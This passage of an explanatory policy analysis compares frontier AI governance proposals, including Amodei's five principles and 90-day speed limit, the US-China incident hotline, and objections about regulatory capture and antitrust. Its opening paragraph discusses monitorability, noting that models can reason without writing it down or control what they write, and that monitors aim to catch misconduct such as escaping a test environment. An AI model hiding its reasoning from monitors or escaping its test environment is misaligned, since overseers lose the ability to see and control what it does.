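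Monitorability is also hard to measure. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. He still expects developers to catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if they also make the monitoring models more capable.

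### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. Full recursive self-improvement means AI building its own successors without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan, developers would have to assess risks before each frontier training run, and government or licensed testers could block a release.

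The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

A fixed wait would be easier to copy into other countries' laws than most capability thresholds, because nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is before the wait begins. But somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. It also objects that outsiders cannot verify the six-week training delay announced in the same essay, since they never saw the original schedule.

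American developers would lose a significant part of their lead during the wait if China had no equivalent. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and ninety days is about half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a twelve-month one. The actual loss would be less than ninety days, because researchers could continue working with older models in the meantime. Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

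Amodei wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. In its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had already opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. OpenAI also wants Congress to build on state laws. In its June blueprint, it calls this "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026) describes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* as Congress codifying recent and pending state rules. That could produce a floor or a ceiling, depending on whether states kept the right to exceed the federal rules.

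Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the floor but doubts that the first two principles would constrain a reluctant company. He argues that the major developers already test their models and that any of them, including Anthropic, could game the risk reports.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China is missing from most of these plans. Hassabis wants his rules to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, takes almost the opposite view of security and thinks it comes from broad access to models.

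The US and Chinese governments have made limited progress directly with each other. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the meeting, China said the countries should keep AI under human control.

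None of this is a capability threshold, but a hotline could lead to shared definitions, because both sides would need to agree roughly on which incidents are serious enough to report. They could negotiate severity levels like those in OpenAI's September proposal. Reporting an accident also reveals less about a country's most advanced models than testing them beforehand, so it is probably an easier place to start.

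### Who would write the rules

The most common objection to these plans is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accused Amodei of letting incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei did not address in his essay how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

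The companies reply that their proposed rules would cover only a few large developers. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Lehane would exempt anyone "operating nowhere near the frontier". Lehane adds that frontier developers largely set their own rules today, so public standards with independent verification would reduce their power.

The exemption addresses concerns about costs for small companies well. It helps a company that is about to catch up with the leaders less, because that company would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. The exemption also doesn't address who designs the tests. The independent board majority that Hassabis proposed and the public participation that Brookings asked for would both help with that. The planned Standards Authority is more exposed to the objection than any of the summer plans because it has lost federal oversight.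 Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

A separate problem is that all three executives want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman argues that everyone should benefit from AI and that no single country should dominate it, yet in his forum other countries' access would depend on rules made under American leadership. The June order against Anthropic's models had just shown foreign customers how quickly the US government could cut them off. Other governments may accept this in return for access, but they would have more reason to trust a test that their own institutes helped design and could run themselves.

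Competition law could also limit what companies agree among themselves. Regulators may see a joint promise by rivals to delay products as an attempt to restrict supply. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar point as a political argument, telling developers to police themselves without a cartel. The design suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist may reduce the legal risk, since each company would adopt the common limits individually. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would avoid more of the problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of coordinating with competitors.

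An agreement that needs everyone's consent may be only as strict as the least willing participant accepts. The Accord is consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI both have capability thresholds and had called for binding rules, but the text they signed with Meta, xAI and Nvidia contains neither thresholds nor binding rules. The companies' disagreements may not be the main reason, because Trump also opposed new rules and wanted the industry to regulate itself.

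Lehane answers that governments and companies should start with something imperfect and strengthen it later, and Hassabis's voluntary tests follow the same logic. This approach is reasonable if the first version includes a way to become stricter. Hassabis's plan does, because developers would eventually have to pass the tests to enter the American market. The Accord contains only a promise to keep meeting and a remark that legislation may make sense over time.
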